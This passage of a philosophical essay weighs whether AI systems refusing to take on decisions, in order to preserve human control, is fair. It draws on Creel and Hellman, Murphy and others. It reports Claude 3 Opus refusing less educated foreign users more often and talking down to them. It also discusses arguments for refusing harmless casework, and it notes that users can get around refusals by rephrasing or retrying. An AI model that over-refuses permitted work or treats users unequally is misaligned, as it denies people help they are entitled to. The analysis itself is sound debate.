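Random refusals are a fair lottery only if everyone has the same chance, and persistent users can often improve theirs. If each attempt worked half the time, someone who tried once would have a 50% chance of getting help, and someone who tried three times would have an 87.5% chance. A user who discovers that the order of the options matters can use the order that works instead of relying on luck.

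Unequal chances may matter less when nobody knows whom they favour. *Let them Eat Chances* (Wasserman, 1996) discusses Jon Elster's question about the US military draft. In 1940 and 1970, critics complained that officials had not mixed the lots properly, because the birth dates came out in clusters. Apparently nobody suspected that this helped or hurt any identifiable group, and Elster asked whether the draw was unfair anyway.

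Saunders (2008) argues in *The equality of lotteries* that an artificial lottery can be fairer than a "natural" one if people suspect the natural one is biased. Refusals that depend on quirks of wording are a natural lottery. It is reasonable to suspect them of bias, because refusal rates have also varied with language, occupation and apparent background.

Creel and Hellman are less troubled by isolated arbitrary decisions. If one hiring manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces, the manager is foolish but, in their view, hasn't wronged the other applicants, because people don't owe it to others to pursue their own aims efficiently. They allow exceptions, such as when an employer announces its criteria and applicants rely on them. A customer might have a similar complaint if they bought an AI system because the company advertised it for casework, and it then refused casework.

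An odd refusal by one provider is mostly bad luck, as long as the user can go elsewhere, but she can still ask why she should have to bear it. The political theorist Spiekermann describes schemes that are beneficial overall but unavoidably expose people to risk, and notes that the losers can ask for reasons. For refusals, the reason would have to be that they protect human control.

### A heavier burden on people with less

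Uneven treatment is harder to defend when it follows a pattern than when it is random. In *More on the Comparative Nature of Desert*, Avraham and Statman (2013) compare random police patrols with racial profiling, both of which catch some offenders and miss others. An offender caught by a random patrol can't complain about those who got away, because everyone had the same chance of arrest, but one caught through profiling can, because the police acted out of disrespect for a group. Avraham and Statman conclude that unequal punishment is troubling mainly when it expresses disrespect or casts doubt on whether the person deserved the punishment.

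Claude 3 Opus came close to the profiling case when it refused less educated foreign users more often and talked down to them. But much of the burden is uneven simply because people with one request, one assistant and little time have fewer alternatives. A developer can leave them worse off without thinking less of them, and Avraham and Statman might find nothing wrong with that.

However, they also point out that disrespect can influence people without their noticing. A judge may sincerely believe that a crime spreading among young people calls for harsh sentences, yet would not have adopted the policy if most of the offenders had not been black. A developer could similarly ask whether it would keep a refusal rule if most of the burden fell on its largest customers.

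Creel and Hellman hold that an exclusion can be wrong regardless of anyone's attitude. An applicant rejected by one arbitrary employer can try others, but when Creel and Hellman wrote, over a third of Fortune 100 companies were using the same automated screening service. If a widely used program wrongly rejects someone, she loses many opportunities at once. Competing programs can have the same effect if they learn from similar data. These programs could pass standard tests of fairness between groups and still reject the same few people every time.

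Creel and Hellman think the seriousness of an uneven burden depends on how many opportunities a person loses and how important they are. A job or a loan matters more than most help from a chatbot. But if an office uses AI to handle all its casework, an employee whose requests keep getting refused could have trouble doing her job.

For refusals to work, providers would need to share a rule so that organisations couldn't take a refused request to another provider. But if they all used the same filter, a biologist refused by mistake at one provider would be refused by the others too.

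Creel and Hellman recommend adding randomness. Suppose ten of a thousand job applicants are qualified. One program selects nine but misses Juan, and another selects nine but misses Alice. If every employer uses the first program, Juan never gets an interview. If a program is picked at random for each decision, Juan and Alice both get some interviews, and employers lose little or nothing in accuracy.

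Applied to refusals, this remedy would also help people the rule is meant to stop. If each filter independently stops 90% of such attempts, a determined person who meets a new filter each time has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer in ten attempts. Providers could avoid this by permanently assigning each user to one filter, but they would have to recognise the same user under different accounts.

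Randomness wouldn't help the benefits manager, whom every accurate filter would refuse. Creel and Hellman think that even a well-founded exclusion needs justification if it is broad enough, and that a burden on vulnerable groups does too. They argue that an arbitrary rule has no such justification because it doesn't serve its own purpose. A refusal rule that mostly burdens people with few alternatives is therefore much harder to defend if it protects little.

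### A burden that protects nothing

In the original worked example, refusals cost ordinary users $18,000 and keep only 0.9% of the decisions with people. That undermines the fairness argument, in which users owe restraint in return for a benefit. Rawls's duty applies to schemes that work only if nearly everyone cooperates. In Arneson's example, farmers run a scheme in which each gains more as others join, once participation passes a threshold. If human control has a similar threshold and the organisations delegate freely, ordinary users' restraint is probably not enough to reach it.

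Liam Murphy's work suggests that people might owe something even when others don't do their part. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, asks how much people must do to help others when many do nothing, and argues that it is unfair to make those who comply take on the shares of those who don't. Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, proposes a *compliance condition*, under which a person's duty to do good shouldn't grow because others are likely to do less. Each person owes only what would be required if everyone did their part.

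Suppose 1,000 people each want to delegate ten decisions, and human control will survive if people make 2,000 of the 10,000 themselves. If everyone complies, each person keeps two. If half of them escape the rule, the other 500 would have to keep four each to reach the target. Under Murphy's condition, they still owe only two each, which would leave people with just 1,000 decisions.

Murphy's condition does not rule out the ordinary users' losses in the worked example. Each user loses $20 whether or not the organisations comply, so the burden does not grow to make up for anyone else's noncompliance. A developer would breach the condition only if it made refusals stricter for ordinary users because organisations were getting past the existing ones.

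Murphy's view also applies better to charity than to preserving human control. Donations to a food bank still feed people if half the donors stop giving. But if a few officers go on deciding appeals while machines decide nearly everything else, they may preserve very little influence for anyone. Doing one's share is then hard to justify by its results, and fair play doesn't justify it either, because few others are doing theirs.

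Some philosophers reject Murphy's limit because it asks too little. If two children are drowning and one of two bystanders walks away, most people would expect the other to save both children if possible. *Against Collective Consequentialism* argues that people who judge acts mainly by their results have little reason to accept Murphy's view. Judged by results, ordinary users might have to hold back even more when organisations don't hold back at all, but only if their extra restraint did some good.

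Van den Haag made another argument that a defender of refusals could use. He accepted that courts would sometimes execute innocent people, and compared this with trucking and construction, which society allows although they kill some bystanders. The burden on refused users could likewise be an unintended effect of a worthwhile policy. But this argument works only if the policy has a real benefit, and Stichter adds that a risky practice is easier to justify if nothing less risky would bring the same benefit. A defender therefore has to show that refusals protect something and that a gentler rule wouldn't protect it equally well.

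### Replies in defence of refusals

A defender can argue that the burden is tiny compared with what is at stake. Suppose a country has 50 million people, each of whom would pay $1,000 to prevent a permanent loss of human control. Preventing that loss would be worth $50 billion to them. The refusals in the worked example cost $23,000 in total, so they would be worthwhile if they reduced the chance of that loss by about one in two million.

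Whether refusals would reduce the danger even a little depends on how it builds up. If every delegated decision adds equally to the risk, leaving 900 decisions to people helps a little. If people keep their influence until machines make most decisions and then lose it quickly, leaving them 900 out of 100,900 may make no difference. High stakes also don't make an uneven burden fair. *Kamm on fairness* (Broome, 1998) considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. Broome argues that tossing a coin would be the fair way to choose, but that you should save the five because the greater good overrides fairness. Someone who defends refusals by pointing to the high stakes is making the same kind of argument, and has given up the claim that refusals are fair.

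Compensation would address the complaint more directly. Stichter notes that a state can repay a wrongly imposed fine and give a wrongly imprisoned person some compensation, but can do nothing for someone it has executed. Most losses from refusals are more like the fine. In the worked example, each organisation gains $450 after paying for its workaround. If each gave $180 to the ordinary users, all 900 users would recover the $20 they each lost, and the organisations would still gain $270 each.

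The money would be hard to collect. The organisations that owe it are the ones that got past the rule, and a government able to identify and charge them could probably have charged them a fee to begin with. A developer could pay instead, but if it gave users $20 for each refusal, some people would make requests just to be refused. Lowering the subscription price for everyone would avoid that, but it would compensate people who had lost nothing, and it wouldn't help the tenants and claimants who were waiting for an answer.

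Defenders of refusals can also argue that the alternatives are mostly hypothetical. No government appears to charge a fee for each decision handed to AI or to cap how many decisions an organisation may delegate. European data protection law comes closest, giving people a right, with exceptions, to avoid some important decisions made entirely by machines, but it protects people in particular cases and doesn't limit the total. Developers can introduce refusals now, and it would be strange to call those refusals unfair because they impose a greater burden than a hypothetical fee would.

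Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, supports part of this reply. Murphy treats justice as a shared responsibility that people should pursue by the most effective means available, including direct action where institutions fall short. But on this view, the case for refusing also depends on whether refusals are effective. A developer whose refusals only send large customers to competitors might do more good by campaigning for a law that covers everyone.

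The remaining reply is that an AI system shouldn't take part in removing people from power, whatever other AI systems do and however unfairly the costs fall. In a 1973 example, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job. Williams thought George could have good reason to refuse anyway, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

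The argument that a refusal can be fair even if its burden falls unevenly is persuasive when a general asks an AI to help arrest a parliament. A soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful demonstrators doesn't first have to check that other soldiers will refuse too, or that the burden of refusing will fall evenly. The argument is less persuasive when a benefits manager makes a request that is harmless by itself. An AI can refuse to take part in a wrong only if there is one, and the harm in her case comes only from what many offices do together.

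The manager, however, makes only one contribution to the total, while a popular AI model might run a thousand appeals offices at once. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that people can act wrongly by contributing to a serious harm together, even if no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. If he is right, the company behind the model has more reason to hold back than any of its customers, because it would contribute a much larger share of the harm.

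A company that relies on this reason has to apply it to its best customers too. If it refuses ordinary users but sells an exemption to an agency with 100,000 appeals, it still takes part in most of the delegation. Even if it refuses everyone, its reason explains only why it won't do the work. The fairness case was meant to prove that the resulting burden is a fair way to protect human control, and this reason doesn't show that.

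### Whether the same complaints apply to caps and prices

If large organisations can easily get past a rule, the burden it imposes protects nothing, whether the rule is a refusal, a fee or a cap. But ordinary users could reasonably tolerate a useless 60-cent fee for longer than a useless refusal that denies them help worth $20.

Full coverage would answer this complaint for all three instruments. But it would make the complaint about disadvantage worse for refusals in one respect, because people refused by mistake would have nowhere else to go. If there were a fee instead, they could pay it, and if there were a cap of ten, they could still delegate their most important decisions. The fee and the cap are both milder forms of exclusion by Creel and Hellman's standard.

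A price also disadvantages some people. Saunders argues that when people have equal claims to something, a lottery is fairer than an auction because it keeps out unjust influences. Wealth is an obvious candidate for such an influence. Like an auction, a fee favours people with higher pay. Returning the revenue in equal payments would reduce the difference in money, but well-paid people would still delegate more.

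Caps can also disadvantage people if a government sets them as a share of each person's decisions or bases them on past use. A fixed number per person avoids this and fits Murphy's condition well, because a government could set the number at what would be enough if everyone complied and leave it there when some people cheat.

The complaint about chance is the weakest of the three against refusals. It barely applies to ordinary caps and fees, because people can find out in advance what they may delegate and what it will cost. It would apply to a lottery for permits, but a lottery would give everyone the same chance, and users can't count on that when a refusal depends on their wording.

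Caps and fees set by law might also be easier to defend against Nozick's objection than an AI's refusals. Voters can argue about such a rule before it takes effect and repeal it if they think its burdens are unfair. Canadians' opposition, for example, helped end the consumer carbon charge. People who bear the burden therefore have some say in the rule, even though they haven't each agreed to it. A refused user can complain to the company or cancel her subscription, but neither gives her much influence over a rule that several providers share.
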